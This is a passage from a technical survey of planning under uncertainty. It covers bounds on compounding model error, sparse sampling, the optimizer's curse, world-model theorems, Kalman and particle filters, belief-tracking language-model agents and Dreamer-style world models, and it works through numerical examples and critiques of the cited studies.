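The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the effective horizon is 20 steps and the error is at most 1.9 out of a possible total reward of 20. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps and the error can reach 49.5 out of 100.

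The horizon is squared because a longer one gives the model more chances to go wrong and leaves more reward to lose when it does. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 amounts to a 0.005 chance per step that the model's next state differs from the real one. Over about 20 steps, with at most 20 in reward to lose each time, that comes to 0.005 × 20 × 20 = 2, close to the exact figure. The growth isn't exponential, as it was for state errors at $L = 1.1$, because a deviation can lose at most all the remaining reward.

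An agent that plans perfectly in a wrong model may overrate the policy it picks by as much as 1.9 and underrate the best one by as much as 1.9, so its regret is at most 3.8.

The worst error over all states is as hard to check here as it was for rollouts, so Luo and colleagues also give a version that uses the average error on the data from which the model learned. This version adds a second term, which grows very quickly as the agent's policy moves away from the one that collected the data. Suppose the data came from choosing between two actions by coin toss, and the new policy picks one of them 52% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the second term alone comes to 32, although no policy can earn more than 20. The guarantee is therefore useless for nearly every policy that a planner would want to switch to. Luo and colleagues say that the squared horizon is why some researchers keep rollouts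 in a learned model to fewer than ten steps.

### Planning without listing the states

Even with a perfect outcome model, the backward planning described earlier has to visit every state. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) avoids this by planning only for the agent's current state. The paper assumes that the agent can see this state and has a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state.

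From the current state, the algorithm tries each of $k$ actions $C$ times in the simulator. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of $H$ steps, and gives the states at the bottom a value of zero. Then it works back up, averaging over the $C$ samples for each action and keeping the highest average at each state. A small sample can represent the possible next states very poorly and still give a good estimate of their average value, much as a poll of a thousand voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one. The amount of computation therefore does not depend on the number of states, which may even be infinite.

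The search makes about $(kC)^H$ calls to the simulator, which is exponential in the horizon. With five actions and ten samples of each, it makes about $3 \times 10^8$ calls at depth 5 and $10^{17}$ at depth 10. At a million calls per second, the shallower search takes five minutes and the deeper one about 3,000 years. Ten samples are also too few for the proof. To guarantee a policy whose value is within 1 of the best when $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards are at most 1, the theorem requires a depth of 203 and about $10^{13}$ samples per action, which brings the number of calls to a figure with about 2,800 digits.

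Any algorithm that knows the problem only through a simulator needs, in the worst case, a number of simulator calls that grows exponentially with the planning depth $H$. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree in which every state leads to two others and only one randomly chosen state at the bottom gives a reward. The states above it give no information about its location, so a planner has to try a sizeable share of the $2^H$ endings, of which there are about $10^{15}$ at depth 50. The amount of search also grows with the number of actions. A crew that can repair at most one of thirty machines per step has 31 choices, but a crew that can repair any combination has about a billion.

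Real problems often have features that reduce the computation a planner needs. If each action has only one possible outcome, one sample is enough, and five actions at depth 10 need about ten million calls instead of $10^{17}$. If the agent can reach only a few states, the planner can merge repeated ones. It can also sample less at deeper levels, where discounting reduces the effect of an error. One such scheme cuts the running time to its square root.

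The planner can also stop early and use an estimated value function at the bottom of the tree in place of zeros. Whether deeper search then helps depends on the outcome model. Take $\gamma = 0.95$ and the model with $\epsilon = 0.01$ from before, ignore sampling noise, and let the value estimates at the bottom be wrong by at most $\eta$. Each level of search multiplies the error from below by 0.95 and adds at most 0.095 from the model. After $H$ levels the error is at most

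$$0.95^H\,\eta + (1-0.95^H)\times 1.9,$$

which is a weighted average of $\eta$ and the simulation lemma's 1.9. If $\eta$ is 5, ten levels of search reduce the bound to about 3.8. If $\eta$ is 1, they raise it to about 1.4. So on this bound, it pays to look further ahead only when the value function is worse than the model.

### The optimizer's curse

Search also leads an agent to overestimate the plan it picks, even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose an agent compares plans that are all equally good, and each estimate of a plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The plan with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error in its favor. The agent overestimates that plan's value by an average of about 1.5 when there are 10 plans, 2.5 when there are 100 and 3.2 when there are 1,000.

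James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. The effect weakens when some options are clearly better than others, though less than they first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the simulation and replaced their figures. With three options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are 1 apart (the 2006 paper gave 0.22), and 0.21 when they are 2 apart.

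If the plans really are equally good, the agent loses nothing by its choice and is only disappointed afterwards. The curse causes regret when the agent acts on the inflated number, for example by paying more for a plan than it is worth, or when some estimates are noisier than others. Noisier estimates produce more very high values, so the search tends to favour the plans the agent knows least about. A learned outcome model is usually least reliable in situations where it has little data, and a new plan may lead to such situations.

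The same overestimation happens inside a search tree, because the planner takes a maximum over noisy averages at each level. If five actions are equally good and each is sampled ten times with standard deviation 1, a single level overstates the value by about 0.37, and most of that error carries over to the level above. Overestimation also happens when a language model writes many answers and an imperfect scoring program, called a verifier, picks the one it scores highest.

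Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the agent needs a distribution for the true values of plans of this kind, say a normal one with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If a plan's estimate is $x$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the plan's expected value is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu).$$

The correction pulls each estimate towards the mean, and pulls noisier ones more strongly. Let $\mu = 0$ and $\tau = 1$. A plan with an estimate of 2 and noise of 0.5 has an expected value of 1.6, while one with an estimate of 3 and noise of 2 has an expected value of 0.6, so the agent should pick the plan with the lower estimate. If the noise is the same for every plan, the correction changes the values the agent expects but keeps the plans in the same order.

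With correct inputs, the disappointment is zero on average, and a large search is still useful. If true values and errors both have standard deviation 1, the highest of 1,000 estimates averages about 4.6, and the true value of that plan averages about 2.3.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately the agent knows $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$. If all 1,000 plans are worth zero and the agent assumes $\tau = 1$, it still expects the plan with the highest estimate to be worth 1.6. The agent can estimate $\tau$ from the spread of the estimates, but this requires assumptions about how plans differ. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) treats the same problem in sets of experiments. Its method lets the correction vary from one experiment to another, which requires a further distribution for how much it varies.

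If the same model evaluates every plan, part of its error raises or lowers all the estimates together and doesn't affect the choice. When equally good plans have errors with a correlation of 0.75, the agent overstates the chosen plan's value by half as much as it would if the errors were independent. An agent that assumes independence therefore corrects by the wrong amount.

### Whether an agent can do without an outcome model

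An agent might avoid the trouble that outcome models cause by doing without them. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by sensing and acting, without representing the world internally. The strip of wire that repairs a machine when the alarm sounds is such an agent, and it makes the best possible decisions.

The wire has only one task, however. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at enough different long tasks cannot avoid learning how its world works. They assume a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent's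 probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then anyone who can see what the agent does for each goal can work out every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof infers this information from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's move east succeeds with some unknown probability. The robot has to try the move 100 times from the same square, and its first action commits it to either at most $r$ successes or more than $r$. A competent robot picks "more than $r$" when $r$ is small, and switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches about the number of successes it should expect. If it switches at 90, the move succeeds about 90% of the time.

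For $P = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.045. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to just 0.06. The bound is much weaker for rare events. If $P$ is 0.001, the error can be almost 0.005, or nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore pass all these tests without accurately representing how likely a rare accident is, even though such an accident can dominate an expected-utility calculation if it is harmful enough.

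Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action, no useful bound on any transition probability can be inferred from its behaviour. This is because the agent needs only to identify the action most likely to work, and can do so without knowing the probability that it will.

Real agents rarely meet the theorem's condition, since they fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents always failed at some goals, however much training data they got. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Twenty states is very few, though, and the agent has to answer separate questions about each transition.

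### When the agent cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the state is hidden. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, answers this for agents that may act at random and need to do well only on average. In his set-up, the agent is told a planned series of actions and bets on whether some observation will follow. Its regret is the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best achievable rate. Suppose half the bets are fairly clear, with the probability of the observation above 75% or below 25%. If the average regret over all bets is 2%, the agent picks the wrong side in at most 6% of the clear ones.

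Doing well at such bets also requires memory. The office robot might see the same corridor after two different journeys, one that leaves it on the fourth floor with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25. If its memory doesn't distinguish the journeys, it loses on average a third of the success it could have had, however it bets on the floor. If a tenth of its bets are like this, its average regret is at least 3.3%, so a robot with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the two journeys. Kaelbling and colleagues' belief state is enough for the best decisions, and Nayebi's theorem shows that some of the information in it is also necessary.

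But the agent needs to record only the distinctions that its tasks test. An even-money bet reveals only which outcome is more likely, and Nayebi proves that even perfect play at such bets does not in general reveal the probabilities. This would not be enough for the machines with alarms, because fault probabilities of 1/3 and 0.014 both favor betting against a fault, but only the first justifies a repair. To recover the probabilities, one has to offer the agent bets against lotteries with different odds. With ten lotteries per question and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. With 2% regret, the limit rises to about 0.21, which is too loose to tell whether a machine's fault probability is above the repair threshold of 0.091.

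Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to a general agent. Within their assumptions, this is true of the information an agent must have, but they say they prove only that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, and a machine using it would only look up answers. The theorem also doesn't establish whether an engineer should build the outcome model as a separate part or train a policy directly and let it learn the same information. To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it, change what it represents about the world, and see whether its actions change to match.

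## Experiments on estimating the current state

An agent that can't compute its belief state exactly can still approximate it. Engineers have done this since the 1960s, when the Apollo spacecraft navigated with a Kalman filter. The main methods differ in which probability distributions they can represent, and many of their failures happen because the exact belief state isn't one of them.

### The Kalman filter

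Rudolf Kalman's filter, published in 1960, assumes that the belief is a normal distribution, so for a single quantity it stores only a mean and a variance. Suppose a robot in a long corridor puts its position at 10 m with a variance of 3. It drives forward 2 m, and wheel slip adds a variance of 1. The filter therefore predicts a position of 12 m with a variance $P$ of 4. A range sensor whose errors have a variance $R$ of 1 then reads 13 m, which is 1 m more than predicted. The filter corrects its prediction by a fraction of that difference, the gain:

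$$K = \frac{P}{P+R} = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8.$$

The new estimate is 12 + 0.8 × 1 = 12.8 m, and the new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8. A noisier sensor would have made the gain smaller and left the estimate closer to the prediction.

If the next state and the reading both depend linearly on the current state, and all the noise is normal, these steps carry out Bayes' rule exactly. With $d$ quantities to estimate, the variance becomes a $d \times d$ table that also records how their errors are correlated. This takes little computation for thirty quantities, but for a million the table has $10^{12}$ entries.

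The variance doesn't depend on the reading. If the sensor had returned 30 m, the filter would have moved its estimate to 26.4 m and still reported a variance of 0.8, even though such a reading almost certainly means something is broken.

Most real systems are not linear. The extended Kalman filter replaces each curve with its tangent at the current estimate, and the unscented Kalman filter passes a few chosen points through the curve and fits a normal distribution to the results. Both work well when the belief is narrow enough that the curve is nearly straight across it. Neither can represent two separate possibilities. If the office robot from the earlier example gives equal probability to the fourth and seventh floors, the matching normal distribution is centered on floor 5.5.

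### The particle filter

A particle filter can represent such a belief because it stores many guesses, called particles, each a complete possible state. Suppose 500 particles put the robot on the fourth floor and 500 on the seventh. The filter first propagates the particles, using the outcome model to move each one as the robot might have moved, with random noise. The robot's camera then reads a sign as "7", and it misreads such signs a tenth of the time. The filter gives each seventh-floor particle a weight of 0.9 and each fourth-floor particle a weight of 0.1. Finally, it resamples, drawing 1,000 new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, which leaves about 900 on the seventh floor and 100 on the fourth.

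This works for almost any outcome model and any shape of belief, provided that some particles are near the truth. In high dimensions, there may be none. If 60% of the particles are close enough to the measured value in each component of the state, and the components are independent, then 0.6% of the particles are close in all components when there are ten, and about one in $10^{22}$ when there are 100. The best-fitting particle then gets nearly all the weight, and resampling fills the set with copies of it, so the filter assigns near-certainty to a state that may be wrong.

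Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, simulated this collapse for states with independent normal components, each measured with noise as large as its spread. They used 316 particles for 10 dimensions, 17,676 for 50 and 100,000 for 100. Despite the added particles, the largest weight after a single update moved towards 1 as the dimension rose. In tests with up to 400 dimensions and 3.2 million particles, sensor noise with more extreme errors slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

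Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, proved for normal distributions that with $n$ particles and $d$ comparable dimensions, the largest weight converges to 1 whenever

$$\frac{\log n\,\log d}{d} \to 0.$$

Any fixed power of $d$ satisfies this condition, so the number of particles has to grow almost exponentially to avoid collapse. The same year, simulations by Chris Snyder, Bengtsson, Bickel and Jeffrey Anderson indicated that, for the same kind of simple example, a 200-dimensional state needs at least $10^{11}$ particles. The filter stability that Golowich and colleagues proved doesn't help here, because it concerns a filter that updates exactly.

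The collapse of the weights depends on the state's effective dimension rather than its raw number of dimensions. Bickel and colleagues define the effective dimension by dividing the variance of the predicted measurement by the variance of the sensor noise in each independent direction, then adding up the ratios. If a state has a million components and these ratios fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, its effective dimension is only about 14. If the sum stays bounded as components are added, the weights don't collapse. The definition also implies that a more accurate sensor makes the collapse worse, because fewer particles fit a precise reading.

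Weather forecasters avoid the problem with the ensemble Kalman filter. Like a particle filter, it propagates a sample of states, but it uses the sample only to estimate means and covariances, then corrects each sampled state as a Kalman filter would. According to Bengtsson and colleagues, such filters handle more than a million dimensions with samples several orders of magnitude smaller than that, helped by constraints that suppress accidental correlations. However, they lose the ability to represent distributions of any shape, which made particles attractive.

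### Robots that find their place

A wheeled robot that already has a map only has to estimate three numbers for its position and heading, and a few thousand particles are usually enough. Building the map at the same time is harder because every landmark adds more unknowns. FastSLAM, which Michael Montemerlo and colleagues published in 2002, relies on the fact that the errors in the landmarks' positions would be independent of each other if the robot's path were known. It therefore uses particles only for the path, and gives each particle a small Kalman filter for every landmark.

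Many later systems search for the single most likely path and map instead of keeping a distribution. With good sensors this is very accurate. Carlos Campos and colleagues reported in 2021 that their program ORB-SLAM3, using two cameras and a motion sensor, had an average error of 3.5 cm on a standard set of drone flights through a machine hall and a small room. On hand-held recordings in another room the error was 9 mm. The program fails mainly where surfaces have too little texture to track. Any such system can also fail where places look alike, because one wrong match can place the robot in the wrong part of the map.

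These benchmarks are recordings, so a wrong estimate never changes where the camera goes next. They measure accuracy, but not how much worse a robot would perform if it acted on a bad estimate.

### Planning with the whole belief

Roy, Gordon and Thrun (2011) show in *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression*, which first appeared in 2005, that acting on a best guess can make a robot perform worse. Robots of the time often computed a full probability distribution for their position but gave the planner only its mean or peak. In the paper's example, the team's robot Pearl, designed to work in a retirement home near Pittsburgh, has to cross the building with poor odometry and a sensor that reaches only 2 m.

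A planner that used the best guess chose the shortest route, through open space where the sensor had nothing to detect. The robot drifted off course and then stopped, wrongly treating its position as the goal. A planner that used the whole belief followed the walls, which made the route longer but kept the robot's position certain, and the robot arrived. (Roy and colleagues made the sensors artificially poor for this example, and it shows one run of each planner, so it illustrates the failure without measuring how common it is.)

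Planning this way is difficult because the map of the home has about 200,000 cells, and exact POMDP methods at the time could rarely handle more than a few hundred states. But a robot almost never has most of the possible beliefs. Its belief is usually concentrated in one or a few compact areas of the map, which move and grow or shrink. Roy and colleagues therefore sample the beliefs the robot actually has and describe each one with a few numbers. To do this, they adapt principal components analysis, a standard method of compressing data, to probabilities. The planner then works with those numbers.

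In one of their test problems, a robot is in one of two ring-shaped corridors. It can work out from its ordinary readings how far around it is, but not which ring it is in. A separate action reveals the ring and does nothing else. As with the office robot's two floors, the compressed belief has to keep the uncertainty about which ring the robot is in, even if it blurs the exact shape of the cloud.

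The method does not guarantee the best policy. It also relies on the robot's future beliefs resembling those in the sample, which is an empirical version of the structural assumptions that made planning tractable in the earlier proofs.

### Estimators that learn

All the filters so far need a hand-written outcome model and sensor model. A recurrent neural network can instead learn its own update rule. It carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, and training adjusts how new observations change those numbers.

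*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) tests whether this hidden state comes to resemble a belief state. The networks learned only to predict the total reward of each action and were never given the correct beliefs. The paper measures resemblance by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In several POMDPs, the trained hidden states carried a lot of information about the correct belief, and networks whose hidden states carried more of it earned more reward. Information about parts of the state that didn't matter to the task fell during training. This fits Nayebi's theorem that an agent needs to record only the distinctions its tasks test, and such a network may therefore be a poor estimator for any other task.

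Transformers, the networks behind language models, use the whole sequence so far for each prediction instead of carrying a fixed-size state forward. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict sequences from simple processes with a few hidden states, for which the exact beliefs about the current state are known. A linear formula applied to the networks' internal activations recovered those beliefs, including distinctions that affected only predictions beyond the next symbol.

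To test whether a network also uses such information, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on the moves of the board game Othello. When they changed its internal record of the board, its predictions of legal moves changed to match. However, the moves in Othello fully determine the board position, so the experiment tests whether a network tracks a state but gives little evidence about how it handles uncertainty.

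### Language-model agents

Most language-model agents have no separate state estimator. At each step the model receives the record of its actions and observations, or as much of it as fits, and writes its next action. The record grows with every step, and relevant facts get buried among irrelevant ones. In 2026 several groups proposed replacing the record with explicit beliefs about the current state. This can help in at least two ways, by shortening the text or by recording what is uncertain, and the experiments only partly separate these effects.

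*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shortens the text without keeping probabilities. Its agent keeps the request, a phrase describing its current stage of progress, the actions it has already tried at that stage, the actions now available, and a few saved observations. The paper explicitly says this is not a probabilistic estimate of the hidden state. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) likewise keeps one graph of facts and deletes those that go out of date. On eight environments in the AgentGym benchmark, *PABU* reports that its agent completed 81.0% of tasks, against 65.4% for the best earlier agent trained on the same collection of examples.

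Most of that gain may come from better training examples. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, an agent with the full history succeeded 48.5% of the time. Removing unhelpful actions from its training examples raised this to 80.5%, and replacing them with helpful ones raised it to 84.5%. Jiang and colleagues then switched from the history to their compact belief, which raised the rate to 90.0%. The compact belief therefore accounts for 5.5 of the 41.5 percentage points gained, though it also halved the text the model had to read.

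Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) also track uncertainty in *Agent-BRACE*. They train two copies of a small language model together by trial and error. One writes a list of claims about the world, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown", and updates it after every observation. The other uses the goal, this list and the latest observation to choose an action. They trained the pair on one kind of text adventure game and tested it on three, comparing it with an agent that was also trained by trial and error but had the full history.

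| Average success over three games | 3-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with only two labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Agent-BRACE without rewards for accurate claims | 71.3% | 60.8% |

The version with two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown", is the closest these studies come to testing graded uncertainty on its own, because it still replaces the history with a list of claims. The loss was 4.5 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. Most scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 games per task. If so, the smaller loss could be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't.

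The last row complicates this. In training, a second language model checked the claims against the true state of the game and rewarded accurate ones. Without those rewards, the larger model did worse than the agent that only read its history. An agent outside a game has no record of the true state to check its claims against in training.

The labels are not well calibrated. Singh and colleagues measure them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. The score fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28, which is still worse than the 0.25 earned by answering "50%" to everything. They mistakenly describe 0.28 as well below the 0.25 expected from chance. Part of the problem may be the scoring, which converts "unknown" to a probability of zero and so treats it the same as a confident "false".

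Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, apply a similar idea to what an agent remembers between tasks. If a web service times out several times, an ordinary memory may store "the service is broken", after which the agent avoids the service and never learns otherwise. Their system stores rival explanations side by side, each with a score $p$. New evidence of strength $\Delta$ in favour of an explanation changes its score to

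$$1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),$$

up to a limit of 0.99, while evidence for a rival drops it to 0.25. A score of 0.7 followed by evidence of strength 0.7 becomes 0.91. The rule counts every observation as independent support, so ten timeouts with one cause count ten times. Liao and colleagues say in an appendix that the scores are not calibrated probabilities.

With this memory, an agent completed 59.9% of ALFWorld tasks, against 54.0% with the best of six rival memory systems and 22.4% with no memory. When Liao and colleagues stored single conclusions instead of scored alternatives, success fell to 28.7%. This drop is weaker evidence for keeping uncertainty than it looks, because four of the six rivals also store single conclusions and did better than 28.7%, so the stripped-down version was evidently a poor example of an ordinary memory. A fairer comparison may be with the version that stored the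 scores but hid them from the agent, which completed 51.8%.

Of the four groups, only Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, use real probabilities. An ordinary program computes the belief by Bayes' rule from a known model, and the language model, GPT-4o, receives only the result. They tested it on a classic problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. Listening, which loses 1 point, gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening a door has a positive expected payoff only if the agent is at least 91% sure, so one reading is not enough, but two that agree give 97%.

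Without the program, GPT-4o opened a door after one reading in every episode and chose correctly in 32 of 40. It did the same when it kept its own written belief. With the program, it took 1.45 more readings on average and chose correctly in 38 of 40. Waiting until one door is two readings ahead would take about 1.7 more readings on average and be right 97% of the time, so the model used the probabilities sensibly. But the confidence intervals for average reward with and without the program overlap, and when Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same set-up again for another comparison, the model chose correctly in only 21 of 25 episodes. On a larger problem, with 64 possible states of a computer network, the three agents' rewards were statistically indistinguishable.

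Chattopadhayay and Halder claim in their abstract to have compared their system with six others, but they could afford to run only two. Neither received the full history, which is what a language-model agent usually gets, so the experiment can't show that an explicit belief works better than the usual method.

In the tiger task, the agent with the program read and wrote more text than the other agents, even per decision, so shorter text cannot explain its result. In *PABU*, by contrast, the belief has no probabilities, so the gain must come from selecting and organising what the agent reads. Keeping uncertainty in the state estimate seems to help in some tasks, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for cutting irrelevant text, and training often mattered more than either.

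All four groups tested their own methods, which probably makes the results look better than they would in independent tests. When Singh and colleagues trained *PABU*'s method on their own games, it averaged 62.7% with the larger model, well below the 74.0% of the agent with the full history. None of the four studies tested a leading model of 2026, which may be better at keeping track of a long history without help.

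### States missing from the list

In nearly all of these experiments, the estimator's list of possible states included the true one. Under Bayes' rule, a state missing from the list always has zero probability, and the probabilities of the listed states sum to one even if none of them fits.

Suppose the alarm on one of the machines from the earlier example has jammed and sounds fifty times in a row. An agent that treats the soundings as independent readings will put the odds of a fault at more than $10^{31}$ to 1. If its list of possibilities had included a jammed alarm, even with a starting probability of one in a thousand, it would put the probability of a fault at 0.41, and further soundings would lower this towards the base rate of 0.10.

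The calculation contains a warning sign, because even with a faulty machine, a working alarm would go off fifty times in a row only 0.5% of the time. That figure is part of the denominator of Bayes' rule, which a simple filter computes and then discards. Careful engineers monitor the denominator, just as they would question a range reading of 30 m when the filter predicted 12 m. A very low value shows that something is wrong with the model, but not which state is missing.

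Benchmarks with a known true state rarely test how an estimator performs in situations its designers left out, because the same description usually generates the world and defines the agent's belief. In the tiger problem, for example, the tiger is always behind one of the two doors. Singh and colleagues chose the headings for their agent's records, such as its location and what it is carrying, to suit the games it would play. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that if the model is wrong, "none of the guarantees survive", and that classical planners fail in the same way. A better test would put the estimator in situations its designers had not included, where the experimenter still knew the true state well enough to score it.

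## Experiments on predicting what actions lead to

An agent that knows the current state still has to predict what each action would change. A programmer who knows the rules of the world can write the outcome model by hand, as a simulator. Otherwise the agent can learn one, usually called a world model, from recordings of actions and their results. Some world models predict the next observation, such as a video frame or the text of a web page. Others compress each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict only how those numbers change.

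### Simulators written by hand

A simulator with the right rules doesn't accumulate errors. Joyjeet Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, replayed recorded actions in the simulator for TwoRoom, a small test world where a dot moves between two rooms joined by a door. After forty steps, the dot was exactly where the recording had it. In another test, a hand-written rule that used the dot's true position to steer it through the door reached all 220 goals. A planner with a learned world model reached 18% to 68% of the same goals, depending on the model and on how Singh fed actions into it.

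Simulation was easy in this case because the world was itself a program. To simulate a real robot, engineers have to measure weights and friction, and a mistake in either affects every predicted step. Nobody has reliable rules for simulating how a shop's customers will respond to a new price.

### How a Dreamer agent learns

Danijar Hafner and colleagues have been developing a series of latent world models called Dreamer since 2019. Their agents learn to act mostly from the model's predictions, which the researchers call imagination. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft within 100 million steps of play, without human examples.

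*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) then presented Dreamer 4, which learns only from recordings, without playing the game itself. One network learns to compress each video frame and rebuild it, often with much of the frame hidden. A second learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Only a small share of the videos needs a record of those actions. The second network also learns to predict what the recorded player did next and how much reward followed.

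The agent then practises using the model, which starts from a recorded situation and predicts what the agent's own actions would lead to. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. A penalty keeps the agent's behaviour close to that of the recorded players, which should also keep it in situations where the model had data to learn from.

An imagined rollout has to stop somewhere, so the agent learns a value function $v$ for what comes afterwards. If the model predicts rewards $r$ over a rollout of $H$ steps, one estimate of the total is

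$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1} + \gamma^H v(s_{t+H}).$$

Dreamer averages estimates like this over different rollout lengths. The rollouts can be short. The four Dreamer-type agents used in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) predict only 15 or 16 steps ahead.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions. It used a hundredth of the data that OpenAI's earlier agent needed, and its world model runs in real time on a single graphics processor. But a first success doesn't show that the agent succeeds often. The agent also didn't plan 20,000 steps ahead. Its discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997, so a reward that far away counts for about $10^{-26}$ of its value. The agent had to rely on what it learned from recorded play and on training for several separate tasks.

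### Pixels or representations

Dreamer 4 predicts compressed frames, but it learns to compress them by rebuilding their pixels. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and early advocate of world models, thinks this is the wrong training target because it wastes a model's capacity on details of light and texture, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a position paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory. A driver, for example, doesn't need to predict how every leaf on a tree will move. In LeCun's alternative, called joint embedding, one network compresses observations and another predicts the next compressed state, and training doesn't involve rebuilding images.

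A network trained this way can make trivially perfect predictions by compressing every observation into the same numbers. LeWorldModel, which LeCun and others published in 2026, prevents this by penalizing compressed states that aren't spread out like a normal distribution.

The Shanghai team agrees that exact images shouldn't be the final goal, but argues that trying to rebuild them exposes what the compression has lost. Suppose a camera films a factory floor where one machine has a small warning light. Either kind of model might drop the light, since it covers only a few pixels. An engineer can tell that the light is missing by looking at a rebuilt frame, but not by looking at a list of numbers.

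There is evidence for both sides. Hafner's team blocked different training signals in the third Dreamer and found that its performance depended mainly on rebuilding images and much less on predicting rewards. But one of the four agents in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* works without rebuilding images. Singh trained a version of LeWorldModel and found that a linear formula could recover the dot's position almost perfectly from the model's latent state, although in TwoRoom the position is nearly all the information the state needs to hold. MuZero, a game-playing program, goes further than LeCun's proposal and predicts only the quantities its planner uses (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). These agents had different tasks and training data, so their results don't settle which prediction target leads to better decisions.

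Models that produce convincing video can still get the physics wrong. Hafner and colleagues write that large video models such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 still do poorly at the precise physics of objects touching each other. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulated balls that rolled, collided or flew through the air. The predictions were nearly perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range but much worse outside it, and bigger models didn't fix this. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a general law, and they gave more weight to a ball's colour than to its speed. This is a problem for planning because a search for the best plan is likely to turn up unfamiliar cases like these.

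### How fast errors grow

The bound on compounding error allows exponential growth, but real models' errors may grow more slowly. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared four learned models on simulated physics, video games and other tasks. They gave the models complete state descriptions instead of images and trained all of them on the same randomly collected episodes. Each model received ten true steps and then predicted the next 90 without correction. The table gives the mean squared error for some of the tasks (only numbers in the same column are comparable).

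| Model | Rotating body | Circular motion | Pong | Robot arm stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network from the third Dreamer | 0.084 | 0.823 | 1,095 | 0.134 |
| Transformer | 0.023 | 0.978 | 546 | 0.085 |
| Diffusion model, which refines noise into a prediction | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 333 | 0.227 |
| MoSim, which learns rates of change | 0.00000013 | 0.0012 | 2,684 | 0.095 |

MoSim was extremely accurate for smooth motion but the worst of the four models at Pong, where the state can change abruptly. Its errors started low but, unlike the others', grew exponentially with the horizon. The smaller growth in the other models' errors doesn't necessarily mean they predict better, since a model that is already badly wrong after ten steps can't get much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that these models' predictions gradually come to reflect what usually happens instead of the particular case.

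*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied worlds made of linked parts, such as software tools that depend on each other. Song and Cai derived an upper limit on how much an error can grow per step, based on the pattern of links. For 50 parts in a chain, the limit was a factor of 8.7, yet the measured error fell slightly between the fourth and the thirty-second step. With every part linked to every other, the limit was 225, but the final error was the lowest of all seven patterns. With a few heavily connected hubs, the limit was only 24, but predictions diverged in all three runs. Song and Cai report that rollout error and planning regret generally rose with the horizon, but in this comparison their limit predicted poorly which models would fail.

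### More accurate models that planned worse

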